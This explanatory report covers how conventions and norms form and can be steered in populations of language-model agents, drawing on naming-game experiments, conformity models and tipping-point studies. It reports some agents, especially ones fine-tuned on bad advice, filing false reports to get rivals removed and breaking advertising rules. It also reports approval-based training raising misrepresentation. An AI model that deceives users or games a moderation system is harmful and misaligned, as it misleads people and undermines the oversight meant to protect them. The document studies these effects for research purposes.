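# Cultural steering of AI agent populations: how incentives, moderation, memory and feedback shape shared norms

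## What conventions and norms are, and what it means to steer them

Cultural steering of AI agent populations is the attempt to influence which shared ways of acting take hold among AI agents that interact repeatedly. The agents still choose their own actions, but whoever steers them changes the conditions they act under, such as what an action earns or how much of the past an agent can look up, to make some shared ways of acting more likely. The vocabulary comes from philosophy and game theory, where scholars had long studied why people come to drive on the same side of the road or return favours without anyone in charge.

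An agent here is a language model that acts repeatedly in an environment, usually with tools, a goal and some record of what happened before. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives a textbook definition that splits such an agent into the model and a "harness", the ordinary code that builds the model's prompts, calls its tools and keeps track of its state. Different companies often control the model and the harness. A population is any set of agents that interact, whether or not they share an owner or a model. A hundred copies of one model inside a firm are a population, and so are strangers' shopping assistants and sales bots that meet on a marketplace.

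In an August 2025 Language Log post, *Agentic culture*, the linguist Mark Liberman predicted that AI agents would form communities with practices their programmers neither designed nor anticipated. Liberman added in the comments that this doesn't require great intelligence. Researchers had spent half a century watching much simpler simulated agents produce something like culture.

### Two games

Most of the theory fits into two small tables. In each cell, the first number is what the row player gets and the second is what the column player gets.

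The first table comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007). Two people want to meet for dinner and do not care where.

| | B goes to Luigi's | B goes to Fabio's |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes to Luigi's** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A goes to Fabio's** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both are at Luigi's, either would drop from 1 to 0 by switching alone, so neither has a reason to switch. The same holds at Fabio's. Game theorists call this an equilibrium, a state in which each player's action is a best reply to what the others do. This is a coordination game, and its payoffs don't favor either restaurant, so the choice depends on what each player expects the other to do. If A thinks B will go to Luigi's with probability p, A's expected payoff is p at Luigi's and 1 − p at Fabio's, so A should go wherever B is more likely to be. Once p passes one half, each dinner at Luigi's is a reason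 to hold the next one there too, and a small accident early on can determine where they meet for a long time. Both players tossing a coin is also an equilibrium, but the slightest change in either one's expectations upsets it. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) reports experiments with language models in a game of this kind, the naming game, where two agents score if they pick the same name.

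The second table shows the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs that the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri used in *The Rules We Live By* (2006). The advert example is this report's own and uses the same numbers.

| | B advertises honestly | B exaggerates |
|---|---|---|
| **A advertises honestly** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A exaggerates** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A earns one point more by exaggerating, whatever B does. If B is honest, A gets 4 instead of 3, and if B exaggerates, A gets 1 instead of 0. The same is true for B. So both exaggerate and get 1 each, though they would have got 3 each if both had been honest. This outcome is the only equilibrium. Trust does not help, because an agent that is certain of its rival's honesty still gains a point by exaggerating. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each agent gains by an act that leaves all of them worse off if all do it.

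### Conventions and norms

The philosopher David Lewis, who revived the study of convention in 1969, based his definition of a convention on the first game. Lewis counts a regularity in a population as a convention when everyone conforms to it, everyone expects everyone else to conform, and all have roughly the same preferences about the possible outcomes. Everyone must also want general conformity as long as at least all but one conform, and there must be some other regularity that could have done the same job. All of this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Lewis later allowed exceptions to "everyone".

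Critics have attacked almost every clause of the definition. One objection that matters for software, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, comes from Tyler Burge. He imagined an isolated society that believes its language is the only possible one. Burge argued that its members still speak by convention, so people can follow a convention without knowing that an alternative exists. For agents, a practical definition doesn't require that knowledge. A convention is one of several workable ways of acting, and each agent follows it because it expects the others to.

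Norms belong to the second game. On Bicchieri's definition, a rule is a social norm in a population if enough members know the rule and prefer to follow it on two conditions. They must believe that enough others follow it, and they must believe that enough others expect them to follow it. For some people the second condition includes the belief that the others may punish or reward them. The preference is conditional all the way down. A norm can therefore exist while nobody follows it, and someone who sees others defect may go back to playing the original game. In shorter form, a norm is a shared standard of conduct that agents expect of one another and may back with sanctions. A sanction is a cost that falls on an agent for breaking a norm, such as a fine, a lost reputation or removal. (Bicchieri counts rewards as sanctions too; here the word covers only costs.)

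Bicchieri argued that a norm turns a social dilemma into a coordination game for those who follow it. Adding a sanction to the second table can illustrate this. In this version, an honest agent deducts 2 points from any exaggerator it meets, without losing any itself, while exaggerators leave one another alone. Against an honest rival, exaggerating now earns 4 − 2 = 2, less than the 3 for honesty. Against an exaggerator, exaggerating still earns 1, more than the 0 for honesty. There are now two equilibria, all honest and all exaggerating. If a share p of the rivals is honest, honesty earns 3p on average and exaggeration earns 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so honesty earns more only when p is above one half. Like a convention, the norm holds as long as enough agents expect it to hold.

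If a platform instead docks 2 points for every exaggerated advert, whoever the rival is, honesty scores higher than exaggeration in both columns (3 against 2, and 0 against −1). An agent's best choice then no longer depends on what it expects the others to do. This is a stronger position, but it assumes that the platform catches every exaggerated advert.

In practice, a norm differs from a convention in that following it requires a sacrifice. A driver loses nothing by driving on the right once others do, whereas advertising honestly means giving up a point every time. The distinction is not sharp, though. Lewis expected conventions to become norms, since a person who breaks one acts against everyone's preferences, including their own, and tends to draw reproach or distrust.

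A written rule differs from a norm because it exists as soon as somebody writes it down. Bicchieri described a culture in which the law forbids bribing officials and many people privately condemn bribery, yet it is widespread and tolerated. An advertising policy that an operator pastes into every agent's prompt is likewise a written rule, and it becomes a norm only if the agents come to expect one another to comply.

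Trained habits are harder to tell from norms, because they can produce perfect uniformity. Bicchieri gives the human example of winter coats in Pittsburgh. Everyone wears one and expects others to, but each person would keep wearing a coat if the rest stopped. Copies of one model may likewise act alike because each would behave that way regardless of the others. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) uses the term "emulated regularity" for a habit that people once upheld by reacting to one another and that a model merely reproduces from their text. Its example is an experiment by Zhu and colleagues in which models often dropped a correct answer after reading that all the earlier participants had given the same wrong one. Those participants were lines of text in a prompt and could not have reacted to anything, so they were not upholding a group norm of agreeing with the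 majority, although the result looks like one.

Anagnou and Salge define a norm by behaviour alone, which also avoids the question of whether a language model has the beliefs and preferences that Lewis and Bicchieri write about. An agent has a stake in something if it acts differently when that thing is under threat, and three behavioural tests determine whether a regularity counts as a norm. "Expects" and "prefers" can then be shorthand for how an agent's actions change with the record it is shown.

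### Why testing one model does not settle it

A single model's leanings may not predict which convention a population of its copies will adopt. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) simulated populations of 24 copies of the same model. Agents met in random pairs, and each picked one of two words. Both gained if the words matched, and each kept a short record of its recent meetings. For the words "her" and "his", four models had nearly identical leanings on the first move, before they had any record of meetings. Yet populations of Qwen QwQ-32B and Phi-4 converged on "her", while populations of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 converged on "his".

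With other word pairs, interaction strengthened or reversed a preference that single agents already had, or created one where they had none. The reversal could depend on population size. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more preferred "gay". Collective bias is a preference that a population shows but its members, tested alone, show less strongly or not at all.

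In a population, each agent's choice enters another agent's record and shifts that agent's next choice, so small differences in how a model responds to a given history compound. This doesn't happen when an agent is alone, because it has nothing to react to. Flint and colleagues extracted each model's choice probabilities for every possible record and let simulated agents draw from them. The simulated populations closely matched populations of live models. Researchers can therefore predict a population's behavior from one model if they test its reactions to every possible history and then simulate the interaction. This is feasible with two words and a short record, but hard to imagine for an agent that reads a whole social network.

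The opinion a population settles on can depend on where it starts as well as on the model its agents use. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) ran 50 copies of Gemma 3 27B. They showed one agent at a time what all the others currently supported and asked it to choose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". From an even split, the populations always moved to the first opinion, but when 45 of the 50 agents began with the second, virtually every run stayed there. Llama 3.1 8B, given the same pair, moved toward the first opinion from every starting point. Because models can differ this much, a result from one can't be assumed to hold for another, and most of the experiments in this field used small or older models.

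### The four levers and who holds them

Steering means changing the conditions under which agents interact so that some conventions or norms become more likely than others. Designers have four levers for it:

- **Payoffs** are what an act earns.
- **Moderation** is the detection and punishment of breaches.
- **Memory** is how much of the past an agent can consult.
- **Feedback** is which results return to the agents and change what they do next.

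Incentives set the payoffs in the tables, and moderation lowers some of them if it catches a violation. Memory and feedback mostly affect p, an agent's expectation of what the others will do.

Three parties share these levers. The developer trains the model and so decides what habits it starts with. The deployer writes the agent's goal and usually runs the harness. The operator owns the platform where agents meet and decides what they see there, what counts as success and which agents to remove. One company can fill all three roles. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "singular governance" for cases where one organisation deploys every agent, and describes how the reach of any one organisation shrinks as agents begin to deal with unknown counterparties.

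In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) built a simulated social network where incentives, moderation, memory and feedback are all visible. In it, 16 to 64 marketing agents each get a product to promote and write posts about it for 15 rounds.

In each round, 64 simulated users vote for the posts they prefer, and an agent's reward is the number of votes it receives. The operator chose this measure and could have chosen another, such as purchases that nobody returns. The deployer instructs the agents to maximise engagement. Since the total reward has a ceiling, one agent's gain is another's loss, and every agent is tempted to exaggerate. This fits the second table imperfectly, because if all the agents exaggerate, they may simply divide the same votes again, while the users who believe the posts are harmed. A way of acting can therefore suit a population well and still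 harm people outside it. The agents themselves face a dilemma only where users can stop believing adverts or leave.

For moderation, the operator gives every agent rules adapted from Meta's advertising policies, which forbid deceptive claims among other things, and lets agents report one another. In the simplest version, any report removes the reported agent, which then earns nothing more. How well this works depends on the agents' training and prompts. In one set of runs, half the agents were copies of Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B fine-tuned on bad advice and insecure code, neither related to marketing. These agents broke the rules more often and filed false reports against competitors, and well-behaved agents were removed from the network nearly as fast as the bad ones. Agents whose deployer told them to win aggressively filed modestly more false reports, and hints about abusing the report system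 brought them close to the fine-tuned agents' level.

Agents in this network remember only the last five rounds, so by round seven an agent can no longer see what a rival posted in round one. Deployers normally decide how much agents remember, and they can add long-term memory as well as lengthen the window. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the short-term memory of a model's context from long-term stores that an agent searches when it needs them. The operator can also keep its own record, for instance of how often each agent's past reports proved false, and can retain it after the agents have forgotten those reports.

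As feedback after every round, each agent sees its own votes and the 4, 8 or 16 posts that won the most votes. The operator sets the length of that list. The agents presumably all learn the same lesson from it at once, including a bad one if the winning post was a lie.

Whoever fine-tunes the model also controls a slower feedback loop, through training. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models on the messages that simulated audiences preferred and on the audiences' stated reasons. In a sales task, the trained Llama-3.1-8B beat the untrained version in about 56% of contests, and misrepresentation rose from 2.3% to 2.6% of its pitches. Qwen3-8B gained almost no sales, but its misrepresentation rate still rose from 0.9% to 1.3%. When the models wrote social media posts about the news, training increased engagement for both. Qwen's disinformation rate rose from 1.7%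 to 4.8%, but Llama's fell from 7.8% to 5.5%, so training on approval does not always make a model more deceptive.

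## How a population of agents settles on one convention

Much of what researchers know about how conventions form comes from the naming game, a coordination game in which many players meet two at a time. Luc Steels introduced it in 1995 for simulated agents far simpler than a language model. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (De Nobili, Iyer et al., 2026) describes the classical version. Each agent keeps an initially empty list of words. A speaker says a word from its list, or invents one if the list is empty. If the listener already has the word, both delete all their other words. Otherwise, the listener adds it. At first the lists fill with rival words. They then become more alike as pairs agree, and finally all the words but one disappear quickly.

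Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli put language models in place of these simple agents in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, published in *Science Advances* in May 2025. Their version runs as follows:

1. A program draws two agents at random from the population.
2. Each agent gets a prompt with the rules, the permitted names in random order, and a record of its last five meetings (what it said, what its partner said and the points it earned).
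3. Both agents pick a name at the same moment, without talking first.
4. If the names match, each agent gains 100 points. If they differ, each loses 50.
5. The program adds the meeting to both records, dropping the oldest entry if a record is full, and draws another pair.

The prompt describes a game between Player 1 and Player 2. It doesn't mention a population, or that the partner changes from one meeting to the next. Agents earn nothing for group-wide agreement and can't see how close the group is to reaching it.

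### An example with four agents

Suppose four agents, A to D, are choosing between two names, Q and M. Each agent keeps a record of the names it and its partners have said, and says the one that appears more often. If there is a tie, it copies its latest partner. An agent with an empty record picks at random, and in this example A and B pick M while C and D pick Q.

| Meeting | Names said | What happens |
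|---|---|---|
| A and B | M, M | A match. Each record now holds M twice. |
| A and C | M, Q | A has M three times and Q once, so it keeps M. C has one of each, so it copies A and changes to M. |
| B and D | M, Q | B keeps M and D changes to M, for the same reasons. |
| C and D | M, M | A match. All four agents now say M. |

Two agents first chose M and two chose Q. The group settled on M because its two users met first, and their match gave each a record that a single mismatch couldn't outweigh. If the program had drawn C and D first, and then paired each of them with A or B, the same steps would have led to Q. If it had drawn A and C first, the two would have copied each other and traded names.

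Real models switch names more readily than the counting rule predicts. Ashery and colleagues found that after a single meeting, Llama 3.1 70B repeated its name 99.4% of the time if it had matched and switched 97.3% of the time if it hadn't. But after a match on Q and then a mismatch with a partner who said M, it switched to M 93.6% of the time, whereas the counting rule would have kept it on Q. With such agents, an early match does much less to keep a name in use than it does in the table.

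### Agreement without a coordinator

In the main experiment, populations of 24 agents chose names from ten letters. All the agents in a population were copies of one model, either Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 70B or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Matches were rare at first, and several letters stayed about equally popular for a while before every agent settled on one. This happened by population round 15 with every model except Llama 2, the oldest of them. A population round is as many meetings as there are agents, so by then each agent had played about 30 times. Populations of up to 200 agents also reached agreement in a similar number of rounds, and so did populations that could choose from all 26 letters.

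These models are old now, but newer ones do the same. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran a naming game with seven model families, including GPT-5, Claude 5 and Qwen 3.5. The names were meaningless five-letter strings, and only the listener added the name it heard to its record. The prompt offered no points and didn't mention agreement as a goal, but the populations still came to share one name. So even without a reward for matching, models tend to repeat what is common in their records, and this can be enough to produce a convention.

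Populations don't always agree on a convention. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested twelve small open-weight models in populations of 24 agents with ten names to choose from. Ten of the models formed conventions in most or all of their runs. The other two, Qwen1.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, never did under the standard prompt.

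### Collective bias and what it takes to overturn a name

If the letters were interchangeable, each should win about equally often. Ashery and colleagues tested this by comparing individual and collective bias. They measured individual bias by asking a model with an empty record to choose a letter thousands of times and checking whether its choices differed from an even split. They measured collective bias by counting how often each letter won across repeated runs of a whole population.

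The preferences of single agents sometimes explain which convention a population settles on. When the full alphabet was available, single agents overwhelmingly picked "A", and the population always settled on "A". But when the choice was between Q and M, single agents of all four models picked the two letters about equally often. Populations still settled on M in most runs, and with two of the models they did so in every run.

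The experiment on committed minorities, agents that always say one name whatever the others do, used the same pair of letters. The population started in full agreement, with every record full of the same name. The experimenters then introduced agents committed to the other name and looked for the smallest number that made everyone else switch.

| Model | Runs won by M, out of 40 | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
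|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 40 | 6 of 48 (13%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40 | 10 of 24 (42%) | none |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 36 | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

With the three Llama models, the name that tended to win when no convention existed was also harder to replace. Llama 3.1 agents dropped Q without any committed agents, even though every record they could consult showed Q succeeding. In a Llama 2 population, committed agents had to make up two thirds of the population to overturn M. When there were too few committed agents, the population ended up in a mixed state because those agents kept using the name they were committed to.

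The thresholds are rough because they rest on ten runs per condition, or three for Llama 3, whose agents also kept a shorter record (three meetings) and were in a larger population. Claude's collective bias on this pair is also doubtful, because a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about one time in twelve, and the same number of committed agents could overturn a convention on either letter.

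A population of neutral agents can come to favor M because the model responds differently to some histories when the two letters are swapped. When an agent had said M and seen Q, then said Q and seen M, Llama 3.1 chose M next 84.8% of the time. With the letters swapped, a model that treated them alike would choose Q 84.8% of the time, but Llama 3.1 chose it only 45.1% of the time. A test with an empty record can't detect this asymmetry. Across the most likely histories, the share of agents choosing M rose from 50.8% at the first meeting to 56.3% at the third. After that, agents encounter M more often, more of their matches are on M, and its lead grows.

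### Whether the agents already knew the game

Language models' training data includes a lot of game theory and may include this experiment. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, gave 14 models the experiment's prompt and asked what it resembled. Most identified a coordination game and gave repeating the same choice as the best move after a match. Many also predicted that the players would converge. Barrie and Törnberg concluded that the agents might just be reproducing published results. They also objected that the simulation's rule for updating an agent's list of names after a match made agreement trivial.

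In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), the original experimenters defended the update rule as a standard part of the naming game. They also asked the models whether they were facing one player or a population, and the models always answered one player. An agent that believed this and kept its first successful name would hinder wider agreement, because different pairs start with different names. Knowing the game also gives an agent no reason to prefer M to Q, or to abandon a name that has worked every time.

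The reply is convincing about the bias and the takeovers, but less so about how spontaneous the agreement is, since the habit of repeating a successful name could well come from the training data. This matters little to someone who runs a population of agents, because the habit has the same effect wherever it comes from.

A better reason for caution is that agents can agree quickly just because they start with the same favorite. Bin Tareaf first showed all the agents the ten names in the same order, and they seemed to agree with almost no negotiation. When each agent got its own shuffled list, seven of the eight models tested still agreed in every run but took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. The eighth, Qwen2.5-7B, agreed in only two runs out of three and took far longer. The 2025 experiment shuffled the letters for every agent at every meeting, so list order can't explain its results.

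### How group size changes the outcome

Ariel Flint Ashery and colleagues used 24 agents for most of their runs. Ashery, who now publishes as Ariel Flint, then worked with two of those colleagues and the physicist Romualdo Pastor-Satorras to vary the population size systematically, in a paper published in *PNAS* in August 2026. They kept the same game and payoffs, and tested eleven pairs of socially loaded words, such as "man" and "woman", on four models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B. With two words and a record of five meetings, an agent can have 1,365 different records, including the shorter ones from before its fifth meeting. This number was small enough for the team to use each model's measured choice probabilities to simulate populations far too large to run live.

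In the classical naming game, each agent's bias stays fixed, so interaction can only amplify a preference that single agents already have. When interaction between language models created or reversed a preference, the effect depended on how a model's choices changed with its record of past interactions. In groups of 24, Llama populations settled on the same word almost every time, whichever pair of words they were given, while GPT-4o populations showed only mild collective effects.

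For every model and pair, the favored word won more often as the population grew. GPT-4o choosing between "White" and "African" is a good example, because a single agent has no preference between the two:

| Number of agents | Runs that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

Above a certain size, a population that reaches agreement settles on the same word every time. Two agents were enough for Llama when the choice was between "short" and "tall", but QwQ-32B needed about 10,000 when it was between "Black" and "White".

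Luck matters less in a large group. If 24 agents each choose between two words at random, the share that picks the first word will typically be about 10 percentage points off its expected value. With 10,000 agents, it will be off by about half a point. A model's responses to its record might favor one word by only a point or two. In the small group, chance can easily outweigh that bias and fill most of the records with the other word within a few rounds. In the large group, chance variation is too small to stop the steady drift toward the favored word.

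Flint and colleagues made this precise with a mean-field theory, which describes an infinitely large population by its averages. They sorted the agents by the record they hold and wrote x_k for the share of agents with record k. The shares change according to

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j).

The first term is the loss of agents with record k who play again and get a new record. In the second term, x_i x_j is the chance that an agent with record i meets one with record j, and P_k(i, j) is the chance that the first agent ends up with record k. The values of P_k(i, j) follow from the model's measured choice probabilities. The equation is deterministic, so populations that start in the same state end in the same state. They all start with empty records, so the same word must win every time.

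In this theory, consensus means that every agent's record is full of one word. Consensus is stable if a deviation by a small group of agents disappears and unstable if it spreads. For most models and word pairs, either only the favored word was stable or both words were. When both are stable, the result depends on which word's basin of attraction (the set of starting states that lead to that word) the population starts in. A population with empty records starts in the favored word's basin, but one that already agreed on the other word could keep using it.

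When Llama agents chose between "less" and "more", neither consensus was stable, and large populations kept using both words. They also often failed to settle on either "old" or "young".

Adding agents doesn't always help the option the model favors to win. In the opinion experiments by De Marzo and colleagues, where each agent saw what all the others supported, the agents' tendency to follow the majority stayed the same or grew as groups increased from 20 to 500 agents, while the model's own leaning tended to weaken. Larger groups were therefore at least as likely to get stuck on an opinion the model disfavors.

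This predictability also makes it unclear whether the shared word counts as a convention, which is supposed to be one of several solutions that could have caught on. Anagnou and Salge point out that above the threshold size, repeated runs produce the same result, so the word fails one of their tests for a norm. By that standard, the same habit could be a norm in a population of 20 agents but not in one of 20,000.

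Flint and colleagues call these effects "collective misalignment", by which they mean a gap between what single agents prefer and what the group settles on. The term doesn't refer to a departure from human values or intentions, and they take no position on which word ought to win. Words in their task are just tokens that earn points, so a group that settles on "gay" rather than "straight" hasn't expressed an opinion about anyone. When the team let agents add short explanations to their choices, the group still created biases that grew with its size, but whether it can also reverse a preference in that setting remains untested.

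### What a designer can set in advance

The list of options is the easiest thing for a designer to control. If agents have to settle on a label, a file format or a name for a task, the designer can leave out options that shouldn't win. An obvious favorite is likely to win if it's on the list, as "A" did. The designer can also control the order. Giving every agent the same order provides a common cue and probably speeds up agreement, so it makes sense when any convention will do. Shuffling the list for each agent is better when position shouldn't influence the result, though it won't remove a preference for particular words.

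A designer can choose a convention by writing it into the agents' records before they start, but this works only if the convention is stable for the model they run on. Llama 3.1 agents whose records were full of Q still moved to M, so it's worth letting a seeded population run for a while before relying on its convention.

Seemingly minor details of the prompt can matter just as much. In Bin Tareaf's tests, Phi-3-mini agents formed a convention in 90% of runs when a sentence described their persona, but in none when a table gave the same information. Llama 3.1 8B agents never formed a convention under the standard prompt but always did when the persona was self-interested. The effect of temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are, varies between models. De Nobili and colleagues found that raising it slowed agreement among Llama 3.1 8B agents and sped it up among Phi-3 14B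 agents.

Mixing models gives some agents more influence than others. Minegishi and colleagues mixed 12 agents of a larger model with 12 of a smaller one from the same family, and filled each group's records with a different name. The name in the larger model's records won 67% of the runs for GPT-5 and Gemma 4, 81% for Claude 5 and 83% for Qwen 3.5. When three models of about the same size but from different families shared a population, none clearly dominated. An operator who adds a few agents of a larger model to a population of smaller ones may therefore be choosing the convention without intending to. Which agents interact can also matter, though it rarely changes the winner. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) found only two reversals, both with GPT-4o, among 42 combinations of model and word pair.

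Group size is also a design choice, and a pilot at one size can mislead about larger or smaller groups. Twenty trial runs with ten GPT-4o agents would probably end on "White" five or six times, which would suggest that the outcome is open, but with a thousand agents it is practically fixed. The reversal from "straight" to "gay" takes at least six Llama agents to appear, so a trial with five would miss it. Large trials, in turn, hide how much small teams of the same agents can differ from one another. In a university statement by Shamim Quadir, Baronchelli said that testers "have to sweep the range" of group sizes.

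With two options and a short record, the tester can simulate every population size from the same measurements of one model, which takes little compute. With ten options, the number of possible records rises from 1,365 to about ten billion, so the tester has to run live populations at several sizes instead, including the smallest and largest that the deployment is likely to reach. Larger populations needn't require much more work from each agent. In the experiments by Minegishi and colleagues, going from 3 agents to 24 multiplied the total number of meetings before agreement by 14 to 19, but each agent had to speak only about twice as many times.

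## When a minority can overturn a settled norm, and when the change lasts

An agent gains nothing by breaking a settled convention alone. A committed group that keeps breaking it can overturn it, because each encounter with a member gives other agents another reason to switch. The critical mass is the share of committed agents above which the population abandons the old convention.

Theorists had proposed that a minority must make up between 10% and 40% of a group to overturn its norm. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested the idea on people. The experimenters recruited 194 participants online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, random pairs looked at a picture of a face and simultaneously typed a name for it, earning money if the names matched and losing some if they didn't. Once a group had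 settled on a name, the experimenters added confederates who always typed a different one.

In five groups, the confederates made up less than 25% of the population, and by the last round only 6% of the other participants, on average, were using the new name. In the other five groups, the confederates made up 25% to 31%, and a majority adopted the new name in all five. In one matched pair of groups, the group that switched had only one more confederate than the group that didn't.

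A simple model explains why the change is so abrupt. In the model, people remember their last 12 partners and use the name that most of those partners used. A memory of about that length fitted the participants' behavior. If 15% of the population is committed to the new name and nobody else has switched yet, the chance that at least seven of someone's last 12 partners used it is about 0.07%. At 25%, the chance is about 1.4%, twenty times higher. Each person who switches makes others more likely to switch, and above the critical mass people switch faster than they switch back. A longer memory makes a chance majority for the new name less likely, so the threshold rises, but in the model it stays well below half the population even when people remember more than 100 meetings.

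Centola and colleagues warned that the critical mass of 25% is not a universal constant. The first naming-game experiments with language models support this, with a critical mass that ranged from 2% to 67% depending on the model and the name. To predict it for a given population, one needs to know how strongly its agents follow a majority and how strongly they favor one option on their own.

### Conformity against leaning

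De Marzo and colleagues measured both quantities in their opinion experiments, where one agent at a time saw what all the others supported and picked one of two opposing opinions. The agents had no memory, and the prompt didn't include the agent's own current opinion. It listed the other agents in shuffled order, under new random names each time. The experiments covered nine models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and 27B, Qwen2.5 14B and 32B, Qwen3 14B and 32B, a Gemini 2.5 Flash model and GPT-5 mini) and a hundred pairs of opinions, from gun control to pizza versus pasta.

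Let m be the share of agents that support the first opinion minus the share that support the second. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 is an even split. For almost every model and pair, the probability that an agent picks the first opinion fitted one formula:

P(m) = ½[tanh(β(m + h)) + 1]

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. β measures conformity. An agent's choice follows the majority more sharply as β increases, and at β = 0 the agent is equally likely to choose either opinion. h is the model's own leaning toward the first opinion. An agent is undecided when m = −h, so a 55 to 45 majority for the second opinion cancels a leaning of h = 0.1, and a 70 to 30 majority cancels a leaning of h = 0.4.

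The formula gives these values for β = 2:

| Share that now supports the favored opinion | Chance that the next agent picks it, h = 0.1 | Chance that the next agent picks it, h = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 12% |
| 25% | 17% | 40% |
| 50% | 60% | 83% |
| 75% | 92% | 97% |
| 95% | 98% | 99% |

With h = 0.4, the chance is higher than the current share in every row, so support for the favored opinion grows from any of these starting points. With h = 0.1, the chance is lower than the current share in the first two rows. If a quarter of the agents start on the favored side, most of them therefore switch to the other opinion, even though every agent leans toward the favored one. The population ends up in a metastable state, which lasts because the agents follow the majority over their own leaning.

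The boundary between these two cases follows from a short calculation. An agent that updates adds 2P(m) − 1, or tanh(β(m + h)), to the collective opinion on average, so the population comes to rest where

m = tanh(β(m + h)).

Plotted against m, the right-hand side is an S-curve and the left-hand side a straight diagonal. If conformity is strong and the leaning weak, they cross three times. The outer crossings are stable states, one on each side, and the middle one is the dividing point between them. A stronger leaning shifts the curve until the lower two crossings meet and vanish. At that moment the curve just touches the diagonal, so its slope is 1. The slope is β(1 − tanh²(β(m + h))), and tanh equals m at a crossing, which gives β(1 − m²) = 1. Hence m = −√(1 − 1/β), with a minus sign because the state opposes the leaning. Putting this back into the first equation gives the largest leaning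 that still permits a metastable state:

h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − artanh(√(1 − 1/β))/β

For β = 2, the square root is 0.707 and its artanh is 0.881, so h_c = 0.707 − 0.881/2, or about 0.27. With a leaning of 0.1, which is below h_c, a population that starts with less than about 40% support for the favored side will settle with about 96% of its agents on the side they disfavor. A leaning of 0.4 is above h_c, so the population cannot settle on the disfavored side. The same is true for any leaning if β is 1 or less.

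More than 60% of the opinion pairs fell inside the metastable region for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. The smaller models generally conformed less and had fewer such pairs. De Marzo and colleagues then tested the region's boundary directly by starting populations at 95% support for the disfavored opinion on 20 random pairs per model. Populations mostly kept the disfavored opinion when the pair was inside the region and mostly returned to the favored one when it was outside.

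The results cover only models with reasoning switched off or set to the minimum. The S-curve appeared under all five versions of the prompt, but β and h changed enough that a pair could be metastable under one wording and not under another. A list of "safe" topics for a model would therefore be of little use without the prompt that goes with it.

### When the change outlasts the agents who caused it

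De Marzo and colleagues used the same model to test what happens after committed agents leave. In one test, they added 35 agents committed to "biological sex classification" to 50 ordinary agents that supported "gender self-identification". The ordinary agents changed sides and stayed there after the 35 left. In another, 225 committed agents pushed a population of 50 away from "renewable energy", but the population returned to its old opinion once the committed agents left. The first pair of opinions lies inside the metastable region and the second lies outside it.

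To find the tipping points, the team varied the committed group in steps, from 30 agents on one side to none, then up to 30 on the other side, and back again. With Gemma 3 27B and the first pair, the ordinary agents kept their current opinion until the opposing group reached a critical size, then switched abruptly. They switched at a different point on the way back. The same number of committed agents could therefore leave the majority on either side, depending on which side had been stronger before. Physicists call this hysteresis, and it also occurs in magnets that stay magnetized after the field is removed. The agents had no memory, so earlier conditions could affect them only through the current opinions they read.

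Delay may explain some of the gap between the two paths. If a step in this experiment was one agent's update, as in the main experiment, each agent updated only about one and a half times on average before the number of committed agents changed again. But the observed tipping points were close to the theoretical ones across models and pairs, which delay alone would be unlikely to produce.

The theory treats committed agents as part of the majority that the others see. If z is the number of committed agents divided by the number of ordinary ones, the touching condition from before becomes β(1 − m²) = 1 + z, where m is the opinion of the ordinary agents at the tipping point. Solving this numerically for 50 ordinary agents with β = 2 gives:

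| Leaning | Committed agents needed to move the population against its leaning | Committed agents needed to bring it back after they leave |
|---|---|---|
| h = 0.1 | 15 | 6 |
| h = 0.4 | 37 | none |

Fifteen agents added to 50 make up 23% of the enlarged population, close to the figure for people, though nothing in the theory makes that number special. De Marzo and colleagues found that fewer than 10% were enough for some pairs. The calculation assumes a population so large that chance has no effect. A population of 50 can tip somewhat earlier and could in principle drift back by chance, though the time this takes rises steeply with population size.

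Anyone who wants a change to last should therefore ask whether the new convention is stable on its own before asking how many agents it takes to establish it. If the convention is unstable, applying more pressure doesn't help it last.

### Where the committed agents sit

In those experiments every agent saw every other, but on a real platform some agents deal with hundreds of others and most with a few. Passaro and colleagues measured how much this difference matters in the two-word naming game. They simulated populations of 10,000 agents, using the choice probabilities that Flint and colleagues had extracted from their four models.

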